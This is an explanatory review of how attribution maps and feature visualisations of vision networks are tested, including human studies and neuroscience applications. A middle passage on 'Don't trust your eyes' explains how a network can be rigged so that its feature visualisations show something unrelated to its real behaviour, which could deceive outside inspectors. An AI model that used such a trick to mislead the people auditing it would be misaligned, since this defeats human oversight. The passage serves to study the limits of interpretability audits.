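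Several attribution methods can agree and still be wrong, since they may share a fault. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) trained networks to attend to the parts of a picture that people consider relevant, and the improvement showed up in three kinds of attribution method. The paper cautions that this does not prove the networks relied on those parts.

### Tests with known answers

The best check would be to compare a map with the true causes of the output, but researchers seldom know them. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) explains that a network may identify a bird in a photograph from the branch behind it, so an outline of the bird is not a reliable answer key. The paper instead uses artificial pictures of circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books, so that only the shape should predict the label.

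In *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023) ran a similar test on simulated scalp recordings of brain activity. They planted signals with a known timing, frequency or position, trained networks to detect them, and tested twelve attribution methods. DeepLift, which compares each unit's activation with its activation for a baseline input, was the most consistent. A method's rank depended on the property being tested. GradCAM was among the worst at locating signals in time but among the best at locating them on the scalp.

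Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal found that gradient saliency often located the signals well, but its maps changed little when they shuffled the labels or randomized the network's weights. The same method had passed this kind of test on photographs in 2018, which supports Yona and Greenfeld's complaint that the test's outcome depends on the task.

Researchers can also set a network's weights by hand, so that they know exactly what it computes. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides tests that use such networks, including ones that compute AND and OR. But knowing the calculation does not determine what the attribution scores should be. For an OR with both inputs on, 0 and 1/2 are correct answers to different questions, so test designers have to choose a question before they can mark a method wrong.

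For ordinary networks, researchers use substitutes such as deletion and insertion tests. In a deletion test, they remove features from most to least important and measure how fast the score falls. In an insertion test, they start from the baseline and add features in the same order to measure how fast the score recovers. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) describes earlier results in which methods that did well on one test did badly on the other. The OR classifier shows how this can happen. Adding the snow on one side restores "wolf" at once, but deleting only that snow has no effect.

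The same paper cites research on medical images in which the best methods highlighted the diagnostically relevant regions with 41% accuracy. That figure measures how plausible the maps look to a human expert, not whether they faithfully show what caused the model's output.

*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) reports deletion and insertion tests on 30 sales histories drawn at random from a panel of 174,685. In both tests, the attribution method's ranking of features did far better than a random order. This is good evidence that the scores reflect something the forecasting model uses, although a method can beat a random order and still misplace many features.

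Large comparisons from the second half of 2026 still rely on several substitute measures at once. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) applies 13 methods to eight image classifiers and scores the maps on five measures. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses 15 methods and nine measures. One of the nine again tests plausibility, by checking whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the labelled object.

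### Whether an explanation after the fact can be faithful

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that explaining black box models is misguided when decisions seriously affect people. She says such explanations "must be wrong", because a perfectly faithful one would be the original model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user does not know in which cases.

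An explanation can also match a model's outputs but name the wrong features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. The formula included race, and ProPublica accused the program of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS, like the program Zerilli imagines, may use factors correlated with race but not race itself.

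Her argument works best against surrogates, which are supposed to reproduce a model's outputs. Attribution scores don't have to reproduce them, so they can be incomplete without being false. For example, the statement "Greying out the snow lowers the wolf score by this much" can be exactly true even though it leaves out nearly everything about the classifier.

Rudin also objects to what maps leave out. She shows two almost identical maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The husky map therefore cannot explain why the network chose "husky" over "flute", though a user who sees only that map might think it explains the choice. Researchers usually show only the map for the correct label, which hides the problem. Comparing maps for several labels would expose it, but showing what the network does with the pixels it uses would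 still require interventions on its internal states.

Rudin recommends using models that people can understand from the start. For predicting reoffending, she reports that three rules about age and past crimes are as accurate as COMPAS. She grants that deep networks have a large advantage in computer vision, and there she hopes to build some interpretability into the networks. Her advice is therefore easier for a court to follow than for a laboratory that already depends on an image classifier.

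*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends the use of approximate explanations in science. Scientists often learn from models they know are simplified, and Oh argues that an explanation of a network can be just as useful if its users state where it holds and test it. In medicine, for example, a map might suggest which biological feature predicts a disease, and researchers could then test that hypothesis against independent evidence.

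Oh's defence excludes methods that do no better than random scores, citing Bilodeau and colleagues. This exception is large because the same method can be reliable for one question and useless for another, so a user needs evidence about the particular question before the defence applies. For the maps of the wolf classifier, that evidence came from its behaviour on 60 further photographs, which showed independently of the maps that it relied on the snow. For a heat map of a hospital scan, someone would first have to alter the highlighted region and check whether the diagnosis changes.

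## Whether synthetic images tell people what a unit responds to

Researchers can check an attribution map by altering one photograph and running the network again, but a feature visualisation is supposed to show what a unit responds to in any image. Several groups have therefore tested whether people shown feature visualisations can predict how the unit will respond.

### How a program makes the image

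Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced activation maximisation in 2009. A later survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), gives the objective as

x* = arg max a(x)

Here x is an image, a(x) is the unit's activation for that image, and "arg max" picks out the image for which the activation is highest. Nobody can try every possible image, so a program starts from noise and repeats one small step:

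x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

The gradient ∂a/∂x gives the slope of the activation for each colour value of each pixel, and η sets the size of the step.

Without further constraints, this tends to produce fine stripes and speckles that mean nothing to a viewer. Researchers therefore usually subtract a penalty:

x* = arg max [a(x) − λR(x)]

The penalty R(x) is large for images that look unnatural. It might, for example, be the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. The number λ sets the penalty's weight.

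Suppose a speckled image gives a unit an activation of 10 and has a penalty of 8, while a smooth image of a dog's ear gives 7 and has a penalty of 2. With λ = 0, the penalties are ignored and the speckled image scores higher, 10 to 7. With λ = 1, they are subtracted in full and the ear scores higher, 5 to 2. The unit is the same in both cases, but a viewer shown the ear would conclude that it detects ears, while a viewer shown the speckles would see only noise.

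Olah and colleagues acknowledge that useful images need a constraint of this kind. An essay also titled *Feature Visualization*, on the Explainable Intelligent Systems website, objects that researchers adjusted the constraints until the images looked intelligible, which removed fine patterns that units respond to strongly. Ilyas and colleagues make the same complaint.

Some programs constrain the image by blurring it as they go, or by shifting and rotating it, so that only patterns that survive these changes remain. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduces MACO, which treats an image as a sum of wave patterns. It fixes the strength of each wave at a value typical of real photographs and adjusts only where the crests fall. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) adjust the image until the activations in earlier layers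 are distributed as they are for a set of real photographs, instead of maximising the unit's activation.

Görgün and colleagues compared four methods on the output units of ResNet-50, a classifier trained on ImageNet. They checked whether ResNet-50 gave each image the label it was supposed to illustrate, and whether CLIP, a separate network, did too.

| Method | Intended label from ResNet-50 | Intended label from CLIP |
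|---|---|---|
| Olah and colleagues' method | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | not applicable | 69.1% |

All four methods illustrate the same units in the same network, so the large differences come from the methods. The top two rows are also odd because the program made each image to raise the unit for one label, but evidently often raised the unit for another label even more.

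### What a high activation establishes

A feature visualisation shows that a particular image activates a unit, which anyone with the network can confirm by running the image through it. It may not show what usually activates the unit when the network processes photographs. For example, a unit may respond to both cats and cars while the image shows only a cat. *Feature Visualization* acknowledges that an optimised image may show only one facet of what a unit responds to, and that searching real photographs turns up more varied examples. The image also does not show what the unit is for, since later layers may not use the unit.

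### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the earliest test of whether people can use synthetic images to predict what activates units in the middle of a network. The test used Inception V1, the classifier on which Olah and colleagues had developed their method. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs they thought would activate it more.

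With synthetic images, the ten participants in the main experiment were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Borowski and colleagues had included real photographs as a simple baseline and expected the synthetic images to do better. Participants who saw strongly and weakly activating photographs instead were right 92% of the time. They were also more confident, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. With no reference images, participants did little better than chance.

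A second experiment with 23 people gave a similar result. Experts on these networks did no better than lay people. Choosing units that Olah and colleagues had considered especially easy to interpret made little difference either, so the result was not due to an unlucky selection of units.

Borowski and colleagues tested people's understanding of a unit by asking about photographs, which may give photographs an unfair advantage over synthetic images as explanations. They reply that people want to know how a network handles real pictures, which is a fair answer for anyone using the network. But they made the task as easy as they could by taking the two test photographs from opposite extremes of the unit's range. Even so, they were often surprised that participants found the right answer.

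### Predicting the effect of covering something up

Another weakness of the task is that someone can pass it while being wrong about what makes the unit respond. Suppose a unit responds to dogs' eyes, but a participant thinks it responds to whole dogs. Given a choice between a dog and a teapot, the participant will still correctly choose the dog.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a test that this participant would probably fail. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different place. They put one patch where it lowered the activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to say which copy would activate the unit more. If one patch covers a dog's eyes and the other its back,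 knowing that the unit responds to dogs doesn't help a participant choose between them.

This task measures causal understanding in the interventionist sense, because the participant has to predict the effect of an intervention, covering part of the picture. Synthetic images should also help most on this task. Olah and colleagues had recommended them because photographs cannot show which of two things that always appear together, like the wolf and the snow, is the cause.

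Fifty people recruited online took part in each of five conditions.

| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 67% or 68% (the paper gives both) |
| Photographs, a mixture, or photographs blurred except for one patch | 66% to 67% |

Synthetic images helped a little, but no more than the alternatives did. People could reach even the 60% score without knowing anything about the unit, since a rule of choosing the copy that hides less of the main object scored 63%. The two lead researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the online participants, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the participants' low scores.

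Some of the difficulty came from the patches, whose fixed size and shape meant they could not always isolate the part of the picture that mattered. Accuracy tended to rise when the two copies differed more in activation. Results also varied greatly between units. People found one unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black together easy, but they were close to guessing on many others. On average, synthetic images did not have the advantage that was supposed to justify making them, although the experiment does not rule out that they sometimes reveal a cause.

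### Larger networks and slightly harder questions

Inception V1 dates from 2014, and better networks might have clearer units. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task of choosing between two photographs with nine networks and more than 1,900 participants. The networks had 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and were about 60% to 85% accurate on ImageNet. Some had trained on about a million pictures and others on 400 million.

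None of this made units easier to interpret. With photographs as references, people scored about 80% for every network, and slightly lower for the newest designs than for Inception V1. They scored higher with photographs than with synthetic images for all nine networks.

The scores also depended on the questions being easy. For two of the networks, the researchers replaced the most extreme test photographs with ones from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, which still activate the unit more than nearly all others do. Accuracy dropped sharply when people had photographs as references, and fell almost to chance when they had synthetic images. Someone who has studied a feature visualisation may therefore recognise the few pictures that activate a unit most, but know almost nothing about how it responds to other pictures.

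Even the scores on the easy task were somewhat inflated. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) reran it on two of the nine networks, but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which give little information about what it responds to. Participants should have been guessing, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, a newer type of network. Colin and colleagues think participants ruled out the photograph that looked like the weakly activating examples.

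Elimination cannot explain the whole advantage of photographs over synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues also showed people a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, and people still scored 73% with photographs and about 64% with synthetic images. But elimination does make small differences between networks unreliable. When Colin and colleagues measured each score from its own baseline, the transformer overtook ResNet-50.

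### A network with false pictures

The images in all these experiments came from networks that nobody had tampered with. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) instead built networks whose feature visualisations have nothing to do with how those networks process photographs.

One of their methods relies on the fact that activation maximisation starts from noise and never produces anything much like a photograph. They trained a small classifier, E, to output 1 for photographs and 0 for images made by the procedure. Suppose F is a unit that responds to feathers and D is one that responds to doughnuts. They combined them in a new unit, A, which we can write as

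A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

where k is a number larger than any activation of D or F. For a photograph, E is 1, so the left-hand term is zero and A equals F. During activation maximisation, E is 0, so the right-hand term is zero and A equals D. The unit responds to feathers in every photograph, but anyone who visualises it will see a doughnut.

Geirhos and colleagues changed the whole last layer of Inception V1 so that each unit's synthetic image was one that belonged to a different unit. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make the units' images show the *Mona Lisa*. With another method, which needs no classifier, they made all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 yield nearly the same image without changing the network's accuracy.

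This happens only if someone alters the network, so it matters most when an outside inspector relies on images of a network that a company supplied. It does not show that feature visualisations of unaltered networks are false. To investigate those, Geirhos and colleagues took images made for the labels of an unaltered Inception V1 and compared the activations they caused with those caused by photographs. If the image for "cat" shows what the network responds to in cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats. In the first two-thirds of the layers, its activations were only about as similar to those for cat photographs as the activations for photographs of unrelated things were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

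Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images, but their comparison does not support a conclusion that strong. An image covered in repeated cats' eyes would produce different activations from a photograph in most early layers, yet it could still correctly show what the last layer responds to. The comparison does show that a synthetic image's high activation in the last layer is weak evidence about how the earlier layers would produce a high activation from a photograph.

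### What the highest and lowest points leave open

Their theoretical result does not depend on how the images are made. Suppose activation maximisation worked perfectly and gave us the images with the highest and lowest activation, along with both values. Could we then predict the activation for a new image?

Suppose two units respond only to t, the share of a picture that snow covers, and one has activation t^0.1 while the other has t^10. Both activations are 0 when there is no snow and 1 when snow fills the picture, so the units' feature visualisations are identical. For a picture that is half snow, the activations are about 0.93 and 0.001, and nobody could tell from the visualisations which value to expect from which unit.

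Geirhos and colleagues proved that neural networks in general have this problem. For any unit, and any rule for turning the visualisations into predictions, there is a possible unit with the same visualisations for which the rule is somewhere wrong by at least

(highest activation − lowest activation) / 2

A person who ignored the images and always guessed the midpoint of the unit's activation range would never be wrong by more than half that range. Researchers have also proved that no rule is guaranteed to tell even whether an activation will be nearer the top or the bottom of the range. Knowing that the unit's activation only rises as the inputs rise does not help. A guarantee is possible for very simple functions, such as a straight line with a single input.

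This theorem, like the one about attribution by Bilodeau and colleagues, concerns the worst case. Training may seldom produce units like those in the proof, and the 82% accuracy that Borowski and colleagues measured shows that synthetic images carry some information about units in trained networks. The theorem doesn't favour photographs over synthetic images, because the photographs that activate a unit most strongly also describe only the top of its range. Adding photographs from the middle of the range would help in both cases. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always alongside other methods.

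### Whether single units are the wrong thing to picture

Defenders of feature visualisation can reply that these experiments were wrong to apply the method to individual units. A network may store more features than it has units by spreading each feature over many units, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls superposition. One unit would then respond to several unrelated things, so no image of it could make sense.

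Activation maximisation does not require a single unit. It works just as well on a direction, which is a weighted sum of the activations in a layer:

a_v(x) = v₁a₁(x) + v₂a₂(x) + … + vₙaₙ(x)

The hard part is finding weights v that pick out one feature. Researchers now mostly use a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations by adding a few directions from a large collection. Because the autoencoder can use only a few directions at a time, each one tends to specialise.

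Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel acknowledged that their study assumed features correspond to units, but argued that the assumption cannot be entirely wrong because people did better than chance. That is true, but it does not show that units are the best choice. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that sparse autoencoders gave more specialised features than units did, as measured by a score that agreed with people's judgements in a large study.

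Colin and colleagues ran the most thorough test on people so far. They analysed responses from 377 participants about directions in six vision transformers. For each direction, participants saw a synthetic image made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activated the direction, and heat maps showing where in each photograph it was active. Some participants then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the direction to be active, while others described the direction in words.

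The clicking task is close to the occlusion test, because the heat maps were made by hiding random parts of a picture and recording the activation. The typical score ranged from 71 to 86 depending on the network, and a score of 50 means a spot of average activation. People had learned something about where the directions were active, although someone who just clicked on the main object might also beat 50. Everyone saw all three kinds of material together, so the study cannot show how much the synthetic images contributed.

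Better directions did not make newer networks easier to understand. Two of the six networks were trained only to label pictures, and the larger one scored higher on both tasks than any of the four general-purpose networks of similar size. People were most confident in their descriptions of directions from DINOv2, which had the lowest score on the clicking task. Directions that were active in a small area were easier to interpret than diffuse ones.

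Other researchers have tried to improve the images. *Sparks of Explainability* describes a study in which 174 people predicted which of two pictures would activate a unit more strongly, and MACO's images helped them more than Olah and colleagues' did. The study used units from the output layer, which are an easier case than units in the middle of a network because each output unit stands for a known label.

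Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to rate images and describe them in their own words. VITAL's images received far more high ratings than those from other methods, and people's descriptions came much closer to the correct label. But recognising a dog in the image made for "dog" mainly shows that the image is legible. VITAL copies statistics from real photographs, so if every reference photograph of a wolf contains snow, the image may contain snow whether or not the unit uses it. Synthetic images were meant to solve this problem. For units inside the network, Görgün and colleagues address it by giving less weight to activations that an attribution method scores as irrelevant, so the image can only be as trustworthy as those scores.

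*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applied a new method to 100 directions from a sparse autoencoder, and four human raters found the resulting images clearer than MACO's. This pilot study measured how clear the images looked, not whether people could predict anything from them.

Automatic scores cannot yet replace asking people. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual measures of how interpretable a sparse autoencoder's directions are and added a new one, in which a language model describes a direction and then tries to predict its activations from the description. The established measures did not correlate with one another or with the new one.

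A direction that people can name and locate may still have no effect on the network's output. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a coherent set of strongly activating photographs does not show whether the direction affects the output.

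## What the same methods show about monkey and human brains

Activation maximisation follows a gradient, which a program can calculate for an artificial network because the network's weights are known. Nobody has the equivalent weights for a monkey's brain, so neuroscientists can instead search for a strongly activating image by trial and error, or fit a network to a neuron's recorded responses and calculate the gradient through that network. For attribution, they can take an attribution map from a network and test whether it also fits a person or a monkey.

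### Evolving images for single neurons

In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used trial and error with a generator, a network that had learned from more than a million photographs to turn a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. Each experiment began with 40 pictures of random grey textures. A monkey kept its eyes on a fixed point while each picture appeared for a tenth of a second, and an electrode recorded how strongly a neuron fired.

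A genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection, then chose the next 40 pictures. It kept the ten lists of numbers that had produced the most firing and made 30 new lists by mixing and randomly altering the more successful ones. The cycle repeated for up to 250 generations, which took one to three hours, depending on how long the monkey would keep looking at the point.

Ponce and colleagues first tried the procedure on an artificial network, where they could check the results. Most of the evolved images activated the unit they were evolved for more strongly than any of over 1.4 million photographs did. They then ran 46 experiments on single neurons or small groups of neurons in the IT cortex of six monkeys, and tested the method in V1 of a seventh.

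Firing in response to the evolving images changed significantly in 45 of the 46 IT experiments. The average rise ranged from 25 to 84 spikes per second across animals. The researchers also repeatedly showed a fixed set of reference pictures, including faces, body parts and places. Responses to these stayed roughly stable or fell slightly, so the neurons had not simply become more excitable. The best evolved image drew a significantly stronger response than the best reference picture in 24 experiments and a significantly weaker one in 1. In the other 21, the difference was not significant.

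Three experiments on one neuron, run on different days, each produced an image of a brown object on a plain background, topped by a smaller, round, pink or brown patch with dark spots. When the researchers showed this neuron 2,550 natural images, it responded most to monkeys' faces and torsos. Experiments on another site that responded most to monkey faces produced a tan area with two large black dots side by side and a pale area below them. Experiments on other sites produced a small black square, or something black with orange beneath it.

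At one site, a photograph worked slightly better than any image the algorithm produced. It showed one of the animals' daily caretakers in a protective mask and gown, and the evolved images looked a little like it.

### Designing images with a fitted network

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used a network in place of the missing gradient. They showed monkeys photographs, recorded from sites in V4, and showed the same photographs to an image classifier. For each site they then looked for weights that would predict its response from the activations in one part of the network:

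r̂(x) = w₁a₁(x) + w₂a₂(x) + … + wₙaₙ(x)

Here x is an image, a₁ to aₙ are the activations, and r̂ is the predicted response of the V4 site. Researchers use the same kind of weighted sum to visualise a direction in a network, but here the weights come from the brain recordings. Since r̂ depends only on the network, a program can use activation maximisation to build an image that makes r̂ as high as possible. The experimenters then show that image to the monkey and check whether the real site responds as predicted.

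Bashivan and colleagues tried to drive a site beyond the highest level it had reached for natural images, and to drive one site while keeping the other recorded sites quiet. They largely succeeded at both, though they described their control as "not yet perfect".

The images are feature visualisations of the network, and the responses of the monkey's neurons provide an independent test of them. This test is harder than predicting responses to more photographs because the images are unlike any the researchers used to fit the weights. A fitted network could predict responses to photographs well by using patterns that usually accompany whatever drives the neuron, and an image that isolates those patterns would expose the mistake.

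This test depends on the monkey's response. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) extends the technique to the human amygdala, a region deep in the brain, by generating images that raise the output of a model fitted to brain scans. A high output from that model only predicts how a person's amygdala would respond.

### Whether the images are equally strange

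Buckner cited the images that Ponce and colleagues evolved as evidence that activation maximisation produces chimeras when applied to brains as well as to networks. Many of the images fit that description, but others suggest a face or a body, and several are too plain to be chimeras.

The generator also affects how strange the pictures look. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, repeated the procedure with two generators. DeePSim, which the 2019 experiments used, tends to produce textures and fragments without whole objects. BigGAN produces realistic pictures with an object in the middle. The researchers ran a separate search with each generator for the same site, mixing the two sets of pictures so that changes in the monkey's attention or the recording would affect both equally. They analysed 154 pairs of searches in two monkeys.

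At one site in the posterior part of IT, DeePSim produced an image of a brown curved surface, and BigGAN produced one of a bird-like creature standing on grass. The site responded about equally to both. The bird's neck had the same curved edge as the DeePSim image, which suggests that the site was responding to the curve rather than to the rest of the bird.

The table shows how many searches succeeded, meaning that firing rose clearly above its starting level.

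| Area | Texture-like images (DeePSim) | Object images (BigGAN) |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior IT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

The same neurons in posterior IT could yield a strange image or a natural-looking one, depending on the tool. Someone who saw only the BigGAN images might decide that monkey neurons have sensible preferences and wrongly conclude that one of them detects birds. This weakens Buckner's comparison but supports his broader point that what drives a neuron may not be anything we have a name for.

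The evidence that the two images share a local feature is statistically strong, but the overlap is small. Wang and Ponce estimated which part of each image best explained the neuron's responses and compared the resulting maps. The typical correlation between the two maps was 0.13 for the same site and almost zero for different sites. Some neurons may therefore respond to several unrelated things, as many units in artificial networks seem to.

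Wang and Ponce also ran both generators on units in artificial networks, which is close to the fair comparison that Buckner wanted. DeePSim's texture-like images produced higher activations than BigGAN's in every layer tested, including the last one, whose units stand for kinds of object. In the monkeys, DeePSim's images had a clear advantage in V1 and V4, but in posterior IT the two kinds of image ended up producing similar firing rates.

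A neuron also responds to images other than the one that activates it most. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports on V1 and V4 neurons that respond in a graded way to most pictures. The researchers used fitted networks to find the images that would excite each neuron most and least, to see whether weak responses also follow a pattern. Geirhos and colleagues' theorem applies here too, since knowing both extremes doesn't determine how a neuron responds to the images in between.

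### Borrowing an attribution map

An attribution map for a person would show how much each part of a picture contributed to that person's answer. *MAPS* (Muzellec, Kashef Alghetaa and colleagues, 2025) uses a network's attribution map instead. The researchers keep only the pixels that score highest on this map, such as the top 10%, and turn the rest grey. If people rely on the same pixels as the network, they should still recognise the object.

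The researchers also wanted people to find the same photographs easy or hard after masking. They measured this by correlating people's accuracy on each masked picture with their accuracy on the full photograph, and called the correlation consistency. Consistency can be low even when accuracy is high. When the researchers cut out each object and put it on a grey background, people were right 93% of the time, but consistency was only 0.38.

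The photographs showed ten kinds of object, such as dogs, chairs and planes. Participants saw each photograph for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it showed, so guessing would be right half the time.

To decide which maps to use, Muzellec and colleagues applied 12 attribution methods to 11 networks. Maps of the same photograph differed far more between methods than between training runs of the same network. Other researchers have also found that attribution methods disagree, but this comparison may exaggerate how much more the method matters than the training run. Muzellec and colleagues retrained only the last layer of networks that others had already trained. If the training runs in this comparison followed the same procedure, the resulting networks shared almost all their weights, so their maps were bound to be similar.

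They ranked the methods by making masked pictures from one network's maps and checking whether the same pictures were hard for a second network. The best method, a version of gradient saliency that averages the map over noisy copies of the picture, had an average correlation of 0.73. The worst, an older gradient-based method called deconvolution, was only slightly lower at 0.66.

In the main human experiment, 56 people saw masked versions of 40 photographs with six different proportions of pixels visible. Maps from ConvNeXt, the network whose pattern of errors was most like people's, determined which pixels stayed visible. With only 5% of the pixels visible, people were right 84% of the time, so the small part of each picture picked out by the network's scores was usually enough for a person to answer correctly.

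Psychologists already had a method for finding such parts, called Bubbles. Experimenters show people a picture many times through randomly placed holes and work out which holes help them recognise it. Muzellec and colleagues needed about 36,000 trials to do this for the same 40 photographs. People were more accurate with masks from the network than with masks from Bubbles (p = 0.016). Consistency was also higher, but the difference missed the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.07). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference.

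A mask that reveals only high-scoring pixels tests whether those pixels are enough for recognition. Muzellec and colleagues describe their method as also testing whether the pixels are necessary, but to test that, they would have to hide those pixels and show the rest. The two tests can give different results, as they did for the OR classifier. It would also help to compare the network's masks with masks from a simple edge detector, because people can often recognise an object from its outline.

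### Checking the statistics

Muzellec and colleagues hope a network can eventually replace human participants. They therefore gave the masked pictures to ConvNeXt and compared its accuracy on each one with people's accuracy on the full photographs. They report that the best attribution method predicted people's accuracy significantly better than the worst, with t(5) = 1.888 and p = 0.009.

Those numbers are inconsistent. The t-value is the average difference divided by its estimated uncertainty, and the 5 indicates that the test used six pairs of values, one for each proportion of visible pixels. With six pairs, a t of 1.888 gives a p of about 0.06 if the researchers had predicted the direction of the difference in advance, and about 0.12 if they had not. Neither is below 0.05, so this test does not establish that the best method predicted people better than the worst did.

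They also found no significant difference between ConvNeXt's predictions and those from Bubbles (p = 0.684), and concluded that the network does about as well without new human trials. But a test on six pairs could easily miss a real difference. The six values are also not independent, because they come from the same 40 photographs, and the pixels visible at 5% are also visible at 10%.

The results for two monkeys look firmer. The best method's masks gave a closer match than the worst method's, both to the monkeys' choices (p = 0.019) and to recordings from their IT cortex (p = 0.017). These p-values do fit their t-values. But the text names a version of ResNet-50 trained without labels as the network that best matched the monkeys, while the caption for the graph of their choices names ConvNeXt, so it is unclear which network produced that graph.

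A more basic limitation is that the monkeys saw only full photographs, not the masked versions shown to the network. The experiment therefore shows that the network still resembled the monkeys when it was given only its own highest-scoring pixels. To find out whether those pixels mattered to the monkeys, the researchers would have to show them photographs with those pixels covered and see whether they made more mistakes or their neurons responded differently.

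### Attribution scores and brain scans

Researchers have also compared attribution scores with scans of human brains. In *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh (2025) studied 147 people who had listened to stories in a scanner. They gave the same stories to language models and calculated how much each of the ten preceding words contributed to the prediction of the next word. Then they tested whether these scores predicted activity in the listeners' brains.

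The predictions were best in the part of the brain that first processes sound, where they reached about 60% of the maximum that noise in the scans allowed. The loudness or pace of the speech could explain some of this, but the scores still added information after Rahimi and colleagues accounted for both. Simple gradient methods did better than integrated gradients or deleting words.

A close match shows that the scores vary with brain activity. It does not show that a word with a high score for the model had a large effect on the listener, or that the gradient methods are more faithful to the language model than the others. Rahimi and colleagues say they do not propose brain alignment on its own as a measure of explanation quality.

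A map is easier to interpret when the network takes the brain scan as its input. In *MAC-Net*, Rahman, Orka and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate the cognitive test scores of 6,500 adolescents from scans. Three attribution methods highlighted similar brain regions, including ones associated with working memory. The researchers point out that the maps describe what the fitted model used from the scans. A region could receive a high score because its activity helps predict test results, even if changing that activity would not affect how well anyone thinks.

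### Stimulating the brain where a model predicts an effect

All the experiments so far changed only what a monkey, person or network saw. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025) intervened inside the brain. They passed small electrical currents into the IT cortex of two monkeys, using a network to choose where to stimulate.

A current in the brain affects whatever lies near the electrode, but the units of an ordinary network have no positions in space. The researchers therefore used networks whose units sit on a simulated sheet, with neighbouring units trained to respond alike. They showed each monkey 4,000 images and moved a simulated grid of electrodes around the sheet until the simulated electrodes' responses matched the real ones as closely as possible.

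They then simulated stimulation in the network. For each candidate site, they generated rows of seven images that changed gradually in a way that should raise or lower the site's response. In each trial, the monkey saw one of the images and chose which end of the row it resembled more. The network predicted how far a current at the site would shift these choices towards one end. The researchers tried the most promising combinations in the monkeys, mixing trials with and without current.

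The results support the method only in part, as the table shows.

| | Did the model predict which combinations would have larger effects? | Did stimulation shift choices overall? |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, both monkeys | Yes, with correlations of 0.58 and 0.53 | No significant shift |
| Experiment 2, one monkey | No, with a correlation of 0.09 | Yes (p = 0.043) |

The second monkey could not take part in the second experiment because the signal from its electrodes had deteriorated. Mehrer and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment showed both effects together. They also did not compare the model's selections with randomly chosen sites and images, so the shift in the second experiment does not show that those selections were better than chance.

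Electrical stimulation resembles activation patching but is much cruder. Patching can insert the exact activations that another input produced, while a current excites many neurons at once in a pattern that perhaps no picture has ever produced.

Mehrer and colleagues also used a generator to picture how stimulation changed the activity inside their network. When they simulated a strong current at a site that responded to faces, a second face appeared in an image of a cat. Schalk and colleagues reported a similar effect in 2017 in a patient who had electrodes on the surface of the brain for epilepsy treatment. When doctors stimulated a region that responds to faces, the patient saw faces on top of whatever was in view. The patient's report is direct evidence that activity in that region affects what a person sees, but the cat image shows only what happened in the network, since nobody knows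 what the monkeys saw.

### Whether control amounts to explanation

Bashivan and colleagues argued that one important test of understanding something is whether you can use your knowledge to control it, though they accepted that there are other views of understanding. A press release that Neuroscience News published as *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity* quotes a less philosophical claim: "Whether you understand how the model works or not, it's already useful".

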